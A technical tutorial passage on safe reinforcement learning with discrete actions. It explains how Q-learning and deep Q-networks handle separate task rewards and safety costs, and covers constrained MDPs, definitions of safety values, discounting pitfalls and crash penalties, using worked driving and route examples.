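# Safe reinforcement learning with separate safety objectives in discrete-action control

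## Q-learning with a task reward and a separate safety cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid causing harm or breaking rules while it does its task. One way to express that requirement is to give the agent a reward for progress on the task and a cost for harm, and to have it learn a separate estimate of each. This approach is easiest to follow when the agent has only a handful of actions, as when a car can keep its lane, move left or move right. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the usual starting point for such problems, and much of the work on making it safe changes one of its few steps.

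### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. The new state may depend partly on chance, so the MDP gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. For the car, the state could include its lane and speed and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

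The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain all the information the past could provide about what comes next. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that observes only a single camera image. Identical images can correspond to different velocities, so the same action can lead to different outcomes, and the image alone is not a Markov state. An estimate of danger based on such images would be wrong because it would average the danger from a vehicle closing fast with the danger from one standing still.

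A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing. It may name one action for each state or give a probability to each action. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones weighted down:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much when γ = 0.99.

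The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can follow that policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state, without planning or a model of the world.

Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. After each step the agent revises one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

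The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the learning rate. The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the agent's current estimates.

Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, behind a truck, and its estimate for moving left is 5.0. It moves left and receives a reward of 1. In the middle lane its estimates are 6 for keeping the lane, 8 for moving left again and 3 for moving right. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 5.32, which is a tenth of the way from the old estimate to the target.

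The Q-learning target uses the value of the highest-scoring next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Q-learning is therefore "off-policy", meaning the agent can explore or follow a different policy and still learn the values of the best one. This causes problems when a safety rule forbids some of those highest-scoring actions.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the algorithm's value estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. Their proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, a look-up table with one entry per state and action, and an unlimited number of trials of every action in every state. Because of the last condition, the guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying dangerous actions, including those that cause crashes.

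### Deep Q-networks

A look-up table soon becomes unmanageable, since a few neighbouring vehicles at varying distances and speeds already give more combinations than any car will meet. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the Q-values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network one output per action, so that a single pass scores every available action. Some earlier designs fed in the action along with the state and needed a separate pass for each one. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate:

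[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, used because Q-learning with a neural network tends to be unstable. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) traced the instability to several sources: consecutive observations are similar, a small change in the Q-values can change the policy and therefore the data the agent collects, and the Q-value estimates are correlated with the targets they are trained on.

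A replay buffer and a target network address these problems. The replay buffer stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the network trains on random samples of them. This breaks up runs of similar observations and lets each experience serve many updates. The target network is the older copy, θ⁻, which the algorithm refreshes only once every fixed number of steps so that the target stays fixed in between. With both, a single architecture and set of training settings outperformed the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games.

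The agent also has to explore, and DQN commonly uses an ε-greedy rule for this. With probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest Q-value. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. With three actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes its worst-rated action about once in thirty steps, however good its estimates have become. In a video game, doing so may lose the agent a life and a few points.

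The original design's treatment of rewards is also poorly suited to safety. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training so that one learning rate would work across games with very different scores. They noted that the agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. If a designer kept this step and gave a car a reward of −100 for a crash, the network would learn from a reward of −1.

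Drawing uniformly from the buffer is also a problem, because crashes are rare once an agent drives tolerably well, and few of the draws will contain one. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) instead favoured transitions the agent could learn more from, and DQN with this change outperformed the uniform version on 41 of 49 games. These game scores show faster learning but don't directly measure safety. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) addressed rare costs more directly. It reserved a fifth of the samples for unusual reward and cost values when training the part of the agent that predicts immediate rewards and costs.

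### Why a short list of actions helps

Since a DQN already has one output per action, a safety estimate is a modest addition: a second set of outputs, or a second network, that gives each action a danger score beside its task score. In the middle lane the car might have these:

| Action | Task value | Estimated chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 6 | 0.01 |
| Move left | 8 | 0.08 |
| Move right | 3 | 0.02 |

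With discrete actions, three comparisons are enough to find which actions pass a given safety test and which of those is best for the task. A continuous steering angle has too many possible values to check one by one. Bista describes the usual alternative, called projection, in which the controller solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the nearest action that satisfies the safety condition. A mask does the same job for discrete actions, using one yes-or-no entry per action.

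*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a mask in small grid worlds. Its software builds a probabilistic model of the environment, computes the risk of every action in every state, and gives the agent a new mask at each step. In one world, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava. An agent without the mask reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training, despite the penalty. The reward curve alone would not have revealed this. The mask worked well partly because the software could compute the risks from a model. A car that has to learn its danger scores from experience will have errors in them, and comparing those scores directly can then give wrong answers.

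### The cost signal and the constrained problem

A designer can put safety into the ordinary reward, as the lava example does, but must then decide in advance how much progress outweighs a given harm. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, a study of lane changes on motorways, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) observe that finding suitable weights takes either prior knowledge of the domain or a long search. Their main objective was to drive as close as possible to a desired speed, subject to avoiding crashes, keeping right and keeping the ride comfortable. Such conditions are easier to state as limits than as weighted terms in a reward.

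The alternative is to give the agent a second signal, the cost c, at each step alongside the reward. The cost might be 1 on a crash and 0 otherwise, or 1 on every step that breaks a rule. Each signal has its own Q-value. The task value Q_r is the expected discounted sum of future rewards. The safety value Q_c is most commonly defined as the expected discounted sum of future costs. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it this way. Q_c can also stand for other quantities, such as the chance of ever failing.

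The two signals come together in the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which both Kalweit's group and Girstl's credit to Altman (1999). The problem is to find the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and d is the budget. With several kinds of cost, each has a budget of its own. This remains the standard statement: *SGPC* (2026) and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) both begin from it, with separate values for reward and cost.

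In a small example from Girstl and colleagues, an agent moves up, down, left or right through a maze, with some noise in the length of each step. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.01 for every step. Each step inside a marked area incurs a safety cost of 1, and the budget is 5. The agent may therefore cut a corner through the marked area, as long as it does not stay there for long on average.

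The constraint limits only the average cost across episodes. With a cost of 1 per crash, a budget of 0.05 allows a crash in one episode out of twenty and doesn't guarantee that any particular episode will be safe. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always crashes at step 300 has an expected discounted cost of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which is within the budget. To make the budget represent a crash probability, one has to leave the cost undiscounted or choose the numbers carefully.

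The budget also limits the policy's expected cost from the start of an episode, not the expected cost of each decision. Many algorithms nevertheless apply it to each decision. For instance, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* uses the limit d to classify a state-action pair as safe if Q_c is at most d and unsafe otherwise. This is a stricter test. If the agent reaches a state in one episode out of a hundred, and every action there has a 50% chance of a crash, that state adds only 0.005 to the policy's expected cost. This is well within a budget of 0.05, but every action in that state fails the test.

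### Three places where safety can enter

A designer can add the cost to Q-learning in three ways. The first is to change the learning signal from r to r − λc, where λ is the weight on cost. SafeDQN, a baseline that Girstl and colleagues built, does this and raises λ whenever an episode exceeds the budget. The second is to leave the learning unchanged and change how actions are chosen, either by weighing Q_r against Q_c or by masking actions that fail a safety test. The third is to change the update target so that it takes the maximum over only the safe next actions. Kalweit and colleagues do this in their constrained update, which they combine with action masking.

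To see the difference, suppose the car left too small a gap to the vehicle behind when it moved out of the right-hand lane, so c = 1, and let λ = 2. Suppose also that a further move left from the middle lane has a value of 8 but fails the safety test because another car is approaching fast.

| Where safety enters | Target | New estimate for the first move | Next action, without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
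| Nowhere | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 | 5.32 | Move left |
| Learning signal | 1 − 2 × 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 | 5.12 | Move left |
| Choice of action (mask) | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 | 5.32 | Keep lane |
| Update target and choice | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 5.14 | Keep lane |

The penalty lowers the value of the move that caused the harm, but the car still goes left into the path of the approaching vehicle until penalties from that state have reduced the value of 8. The mask prevents this immediately, but it leaves the 8 in the target, so the first move gets credit for a follow-up the car will never make. The constrained update removes that credit. It ignores the cost of the small gap because its safety rule changes the set of permitted actions, not the reward.

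### Three routes

We can compare the formulations by hand on a smaller problem. A robot picks one of three routes at the start of each episode, which ends when the robot arrives or crashes.

| Route | Task reward | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | 0.05 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 |

The crash budget is 0.05. The rewards don't include a penalty for crashes, and the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The robot makes only one decision, so discounting has no effect, and the reward and crash columns are Q_r and Q_c. Which route will the robot choose under each formulation?

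## Deciding what the safety objective measures

In the three-route example, the robot decides once and crashes at most once, so the crash column gives its expected cost, its probability of crashing and its expected number of crashes. These three numbers differ over a car trip, which involves hundreds of decisions. A designer therefore has to choose what Q_c estimates before choosing a method for keeping it low.

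### Four kinds of safety value

The most common choice, the expected discounted sum of future costs, has a target like the one for the task value, with the cost in place of the reward:

target: c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Every violation adds to the total. If each step in violation adds 1, a car that scrapes along a barrier for ten steps accumulates a total of nearly 10, while a head-on crash that ends the episode adds 1.

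A designer who cares only about whether the car ever fails can use the probability of reaching a failure state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic of this kind. With I(s) equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, the safety value satisfies

Q_c(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

The factor 1 − I(s) stops the sum at the first failure, so the value never exceeds 1. With γ = 1, the value is the probability that the policy ever fails. With a smaller γ, a failure k steps away has weight γᵏ.

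Setting γ = 1 can make errors in the estimates permanent. Suppose a parked car stays in one state forever and never fails. With γ = 1, the equation for that state reduces to Q_c = Q_c, which any number satisfies, so a mistaken initial estimate of 0.7 is never corrected. With γ = 0.99, it becomes Q_c = 0.99 Q_c, which only 0 satisfies. A discount factor below 1 makes the update a contraction, meaning each round of updates shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (2024) deals with the missing contraction differently, by using the fact that safety is a yes-or-no property.

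An undiscounted count of violations over the next H steps also avoids the problem:

Q_c^H(s, a) = E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{H−1} ]

target for h steps: c + Q_c^{h−1}(s′, a′), with Q_c⁰ = 0

The safety objective can be the expected number of violations over the next H steps. The agent learns one-step values, uses them to learn two-step values, and so on up to H. Kalweit's group used such a count for lane changes. The count is easy to interpret, for example as the expected number of violations in the next five seconds. It weights every violation within the horizon fully and ignores any beyond it. It also needs an estimate for each action at every horizon up to H, so three actions and H = 20 require 60 safety outputs.

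The remaining choice measures how close the agent comes to failure. It needs a margin g(s) that is positive in permitted states and negative in failure states, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle minus two metres. The safety value is the smallest margin along the path. Since larger values are now safer, it is clearer to write it as Q_m:

Q_m(s, a) = min{ g(s), max Q_m(s′, a′) }

The maximum assumes that the agent will do its best to stay safe from the next step on.

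### The discounted safety Bellman equation

The worst margin comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that finds the states from which a controller can avoid failure indefinitely. Exact solutions are practical only for systems with up to about five continuous state variables, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021). Q-learning could handle larger systems, but the equation above has the parked-car problem. If the car's margin is 10 metres, the equation becomes Q_m = min{10, Q_m}, which is true for any value of Q_m up to 10.

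Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the ambiguity with a discounted version:

Q_m(s, a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max Q_m(s′, a′) }

γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and the current margin is the worst one; otherwise, the worst margin may come later. For the parked car, the only solution is now 10. Fisac and colleagues checked values learned by Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, and used related learning methods on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

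The discount introduces its own error because it mixes the present margin into the answer. Suppose a car will crash in two steps whatever it does, with margins of 20 metres now, 8 at the next step and −2 from then on.

| γ | Value one step before the crash | Value two steps before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
| 0.99 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

At γ = 0.9, the car that can no longer avoid failure still has a positive value two steps before it fails, so it is wrongly classified as safe. Training therefore starts with a low γ, which makes early errors shrink quickly, and then raises it towards 1, which brings the learned boundary between safe and unsafe states closer to the true one. Raising γ too early brings back the slow error correction that the discount was meant to prevent.

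Theorists still disagree about this compromise. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac's group for inserting the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that keeps the exact boundary, and its numerical results closely match Hamilton-Jacobi solutions. Applied work, such as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), still uses a discounted equation whose solution approaches the exact one only as γ goes to 1.

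In practice, one-step updates may cause more error than the discount does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, learned safety values for a simulated humanoid robot on flat ground, on rough ground and among moving obstacles. The discounted one-step update, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, rated as safe 49% to 60% of the states that led to a violation. Without the discount, the figure was similar, at 47% to 60%. Both did badly because each update carries information about a violation back only one step. When each target instead included the worst margin over a random number of future steps, averaging 100 before truncation, the error fell to between 0.2% and 6.5%. On a real robot the error fell less, from 45% to 20% in the balance task and from 72% to 31% in the collision task.

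Random outcomes cause another problem, because the update then averages over next states. If an action leads to a final worst margin of +20 metres half the time and −2 metres the other half, the average is +9 metres, which is positive even though half the paths end in failure.

The cost-based values are averages, so they also fail to distinguish frequent small costs from rare disasters. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode has the same expected cost as one that incurs 20 in one episode out of twenty and 0 in the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. For the worst 5%, it is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second. To use CVaR, the agent has to learn about the spread of costs as well as their mean, and it needs enough bad episodes to estimate the tail.

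### How discounting hides danger

Suppose an agent has a 0.001 probability of a violation at every step, with a cost of 1 each time, and γ = 0.99. Its discounted expected cost is

0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same behaviour gives quite different numbers depending on what Q_c measures:

| Quantity | Value |
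|---|---|
| Discounted expected cost, γ = 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Discounted probability of failure, γ = 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Expected violations in 100 steps | 0.10 |
| Expected violations in 1,000 steps | 1.00 |
| Chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps | 0.63 |

A designer who reads a discounted-cost budget of 0.1 as a 10% risk per trip underestimates the risk by a factor of six. The second half of a 1,000-step trip carries less than 1% of the weight in the discounted sum. Keeping the chance of a violation over the whole trip to 10% requires a per-step violation probability of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a budget of about 0.01.

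Tightening the budget works here because the risk is the same at every step. But discounting can also rank two actions in the wrong order when the crashes they might cause are different numbers of steps away. Suppose one action has a 5% chance of causing an immediate crash, and another has a 50% chance of causing one 300 steps later. At γ = 0.99, their discounted costs are 0.05 and about 0.025. The second action is ten times as likely to cause a crash but has about half the discounted cost, and changing the budget cannot reverse that order.

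*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate safe states from irrecoverable ones, which are not yet unsafe but lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. The paper's example of an irrecoverable state is a car one metre from the kerb at 80 km/h. Discounting shrinks a fixed penalty for failure when the failure is further away, which makes the values of safe and irrecoverable states hard to tell apart. The paper therefore uses a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which grows with the time t in the episode. At γ = 0.99 this is 100 at the start and about 2,000 at step 300, which exactly offsets the discounting back to the start. Safe steps earn at most 1 each, or 100 in total after discounting, so no run of safe steps can outweigh the failure. In theory, a threshold of zero then separates safe states from irrecoverable ones. The method needs time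 as part of the state. It also needs a fixed maximum episode length, because otherwise the penalty would grow without limit.

### Which later policy the safety value assumes

The danger of an action depends on what the agent does next, so computing the target for Q_c requires assuming a policy for the later steps. The three common choices are the safest possible policy, the policy that is greedy for the task, and the policy the agent is following.

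Take the car in the right-hand lane behind the truck. Suppose that moving left carries no risk in itself and that staying put carries a crash probability of 0.03 whatever happens later. In the middle lane it has the same options as before: keep its lane (task value 6, crash probability 0.01), move left again (8 and 0.08) or move right (3 and 0.02). The policy it is following keeps the lane half the time and moves left the other half. With no discount and a limit of 0.05 per action, the assumptions give these answers:

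| Assumed later policy | Next-state term in the target | Q_c of moving left | Within the limit? | Safer than staying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | lowest Q_c(s′, a′) | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Task-greedy | Q_c of the action with the highest Q_r | 0.08 | No | No |
| Being followed | average Q_c under π | 0.045 | Yes | No |

All three values are correct, but they measure different things. The safest-policy value shows whether the car could still avoid a crash. It is a sound basis for decisions if a safety controller will take over when necessary, as in the filter by Sue and colleagues, which replaces a rejected action with the one that has the highest safety value. Since this value doesn't depend on the task, the same filter can work with many task policies. Without such a takeover, the value overestimates safety. The car in the example moves left because keeping the lane afterwards would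 be safe, but then it moves left again.

The task-greedy value measures safety when nothing restrains the agent's choices. Once a mask or penalty changes those choices, the value no longer matches the agent's behavior, and using it may rule out actions that the restrained agent could take safely. The value can also jump during training. If two next actions have almost equal task values, a tiny change in either can switch the greedy choice from the action with a safety value of 0.01 to the one with a safety value of 0.08.

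The safety value of the current policy describes the agent's actual behaviour, but its estimate must be updated quickly enough to track changes in that behaviour. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, address this by updating the safety value faster than the value that determines the policy. They also note that the current policy generally stays safe from only a subset of the states from which some policy could. An agent may therefore reject an action because it hasn't yet learned how to act safely afterwards.

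Old data can distort this value further. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a replay buffer contains actions from early, unsafe policies. If the target uses those recorded next actions, a cautious action looks dangerous because a risky one followed it. They instead trained the safety critic on new episodes that excluded actions the critic rated above a risk threshold.

### Where the signal comes from

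The simplest source of safety labels is a record of failures. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that a catastrophe, such as a robot falling or dropping an object, is easy to recognise, even though the conditions leading to it are hard to specify in advance. They suggest collecting failures where they do little harm, such as in simulation or with a slow-moving robot, or using existing records such as those of car accidents. However, the labels are sparse, and a recording that stops early may miss a failure. Chen and colleagues had to assume that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would stay safe, and they acknowledge that this can bias the labels.

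Written rules can supply a signal before anything goes wrong. Under a rule to stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, the margin at every step is the time gap minus two seconds. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) derives such margins from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that hold over time. A rule can only cover dangers its author thought of, and following it may not prevent the harm it was written for.

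Demonstrations are useful when people can act safely but can't write down how. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method for learning from safe human behaviour when the agent can observe the task reward but not the cost. A classifier estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The safety reward is log φ(s), which is close to 0 for a familiar state, −0.7 at φ = 0.5 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01. The agent learns mostly from the task reward in familiar states and mostly from the safety reward in unfamiliar ones, where the loss also penalises any Q-value above a bound taken from the closest demonstrated state. The agent can therefore still learn to value actions that lead back to familiar states.

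SafeQIL learns a single Q-value that mixes task and safety, so it has no separate Q_c to set a budget on. Despite the paper's "Q-learning perspective", the implementation builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside its value estimates. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations per task and three random seeds. The baselines included ordinary SAC, which ignores safety, and VICRL, which tries to infer the hidden constraints. Each cell gives mean reward and then mean cost per episode.

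| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% relative to SAC. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that it consistently reduces cost compared with methods that infer constraints, but VICRL had a lower mean cost on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL's advantage over VICRL on the button and pushing tasks was a less negative reward. The human demonstrator had no violations on any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them, so SafeQIL learned only part of what the demonstrations showed.

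On the goal task, removing the safety reward for unfamiliar states raised SafeQIL's cost from 34 to 45. Removing the bound on Q-values lowered the mean cost to 29 but made it vary about five times as much between seeds, so the bound appears to help by making results more consistent. More demonstrations generally made results worse. With eight times as many on the goal task, SafeQIL's mean cost plus one standard deviation rose slightly above SAC's. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days, which left the agent with conflicting examples for similar states. The classifier also measures how unfamiliar a state is, so a safe route that no demonstrator took will look dangerous, and more data may not fix this.

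### Symptoms of a badly chosen signal

If Q_c stays low while violations accumulate on long runs, the discount factor may be too low or the horizon too short, or Q_c may describe a safer policy than the one in use. Comparing predicted with observed violations over whole episodes will show the mismatch, and recomputing the prediction for the policy in use will help separate the two causes.

Late warnings suggest that information about failures isn't reaching early enough states. Chen and colleagues measured how long before a violation the safety value first gave a warning. In simulation, the one-step update gave about 22% of the longest possible warning, and their multi-step method gave at least 98%.

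An agent that refuses nearly every action may have learned from old data that recorded reckless behavior, or from demonstrations that cover too few situations. An agent that repeatedly grazes obstacles may have a safety signal that is the same for a near miss as for a wide berth. Hsu and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated particle to reach a target, with a fixed penalty for hitting an obstacle. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the particle often passed close to the obstacles, whereas an objective based on margins kept it further away.

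If crashes become more common as the total cost falls, the problem is probably in how episodes end. Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden lane and 1 for a crash, which ends the episode. If the car needs 30 more steps to leave the lane, crashing immediately adds 1 to the total and driving on adds 30, so an agent that minimises this cost will learn to crash. Giving crashes their own Q_c and budget stops the agent from trading a crash for fewer steps in the forbidden lane.

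## Discouraging unsafe actions with penalties and extra losses

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract a fixed amount, P, from the reward each time one happens. The agent then needs only ordinary Q-learning and a single Q-value. In the three-route example, each route is worth its task reward minus P times its crash probability:

| Penalty P | Slow | Middle | Fast | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
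| 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Fast |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Fast |
| 60 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Slow or fast |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Slow |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Slow |

The fast route earns 6 more than the slow one and adds 0.10 to the crash probability, so the two are equal at P = 6 / 0.10 = 60. The robot takes the fast route when P is below 60, even though its crash probability is twice the budget, and the slow route when P is above 60. No penalty makes it choose the middle route, the best single route within the budget, because the middle route beats the slow one only if P is below 40 and the fast one only if P is above 80.

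A robot that tossed a coin to choose between the slow and fast routes would crash 5% of the time, the same as on the middle route, but would earn 7 on average instead of 6. Its score would therefore be 1 higher than the middle route's at every value of P. That score is the average of the slow and fast routes' scores, so one of those two routes always scores at least as well as the coin toss, and the middle route never scores best.

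The threshold also changes between decisions. In the middle lane, moving left again is worth 8 with a crash probability of 0.08, and keeping the lane is worth 6 with a crash probability of 0.01. Any penalty above 2 / 0.07, or about 29, makes the car keep its lane. A penalty of 40 would therefore restrain the car but not the robot. With a single penalty, an agent that faces many kinds of decision may take too much risk in some and be too cautious in others.

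### How large the penalty must be

Penalties have stronger theoretical guarantees when outcomes aren't random and the aim is never to fail. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that in such systems, any penalty above some finite threshold makes the optimal policy avoid failure wherever possible. That policy is also the best for the task among those that never fail. Designers usually can't compute the threshold, because it depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the dynamics of the system.

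*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient size by assuming that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. In its model, a failed agent stays in the failure state and pays K at every step from then on. In the worst case, the unsafe path earns the highest possible reward for H steps before failing, and the safe path earns the lowest possible reward forever. The safe path still has the higher value if

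K > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, incurring the penalty K at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of about 11 for H = 10, 170 for H = 100 and 1,900 for H = 300. The equivalent penalty grows with H to offset the discounting of later failures.

Random outcomes can push the requirement higher still. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a reward on entering an unsafe state that would make the optimal policy minimise the chance of ending there, whatever the task. Their formula is

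(R_MIN − R_MAX) × D / C

D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across all states, in their chances of ending safely from the same state, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. For the three routes, D = 1, C = 0.05 and the rewards run from 4 to 10, which gives a crash reward of −120. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but the three routes are a counterexample, because any crash reward below −50 (the fast route's 10 minus a penalty of 60) is enough.

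Since D and C are hard to estimate, the practical version of the method sets the crash reward to the lowest value the agent has estimated so far minus the highest. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested it with table-based Q-learning in a grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties led to policies that soon ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when actions became more random. The method applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad.

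### Penalties that are too small, too large or too rare

When a penalty is too small, reward usually rises while the rate of violations stays steady. Unusually short episodes are a worse sign, since crashing can lose the agent less reward than continuing, as it did for the car in the forbidden lane. In a small example from *ROSARL*, every step subtracts 1 from the reward, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away, so the penalty must exceed 2 to make the goal the better choice.

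A penalty that is too large makes the agent overly cautious, and even one of about the right size can make learning erratic. At P = 50, the fast route is still the robot's best choice, with an average reward of 5 per trip against 4 for the slow route. But the robot must learn this from rewards of 10 on most trips and −40 on one trip in ten. With a learning rate of 0.1, one crash cuts its estimate for the fast route from 5 to 0.5, and it switches to the slow route. It then needs five crash-free trips on the fast route to raise the estimate above 4. If it explores at random on a tenth of its trips, it tries the fast route about once in thirty trips, so recovery takes around 150 trips.

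Massiani's group warns that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and expects the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Finding that penalty can take a long search, and some algorithms instead adjust the weight during training. Fixed penalties are still common, including as baselines in lane-changing studies. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) trains a DQN to choose control settings for a quadcopter and assigns large negative rewards when a flight leaves its permitted conditions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 as baselines. Its quadrotor baselines start from a policy that can already follow a path, partly to avoid poor early exploration.

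Even a penalty of the right size can fail if the agent rarely receives it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) describes how a DQN forgets past crashes. Once it has learned to avoid crashing, it adds few new crashes to its replay buffer, and uneventful steps gradually replace the old ones. The training data then no longer keeps the values of dangerous actions low. Because all states share the same network weights, updates for other states can raise these values, and the agent starts crashing again. A look-up table doesn't have this problem because each entry changes only when the agent revisits it.

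Keeping every experience forever wouldn't fully solve this. If a buffer of a million steps contains ten crashes, only about one in 3,000 random batches of 32 steps includes a crash, and crashes become a smaller share of the buffer as the agent keeps driving safely.

More recent experiments support the link between forgetting and the buffer. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. An SAC agent with a buffer of a million steps could still park in the first kind of space until about step 1.25 million, when new data had replaced half of its examples of that task. PPO, which discards its data after each update, lost the skill soon after the first change of task. Forgetting also happens within a single task, and *Efficient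 Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a large replay buffer largely masks it. In the Q-learning experiments of *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), however, intermediate buffer sizes worked best because very large buffers replayed outdated experience.

### Intrinsic fear

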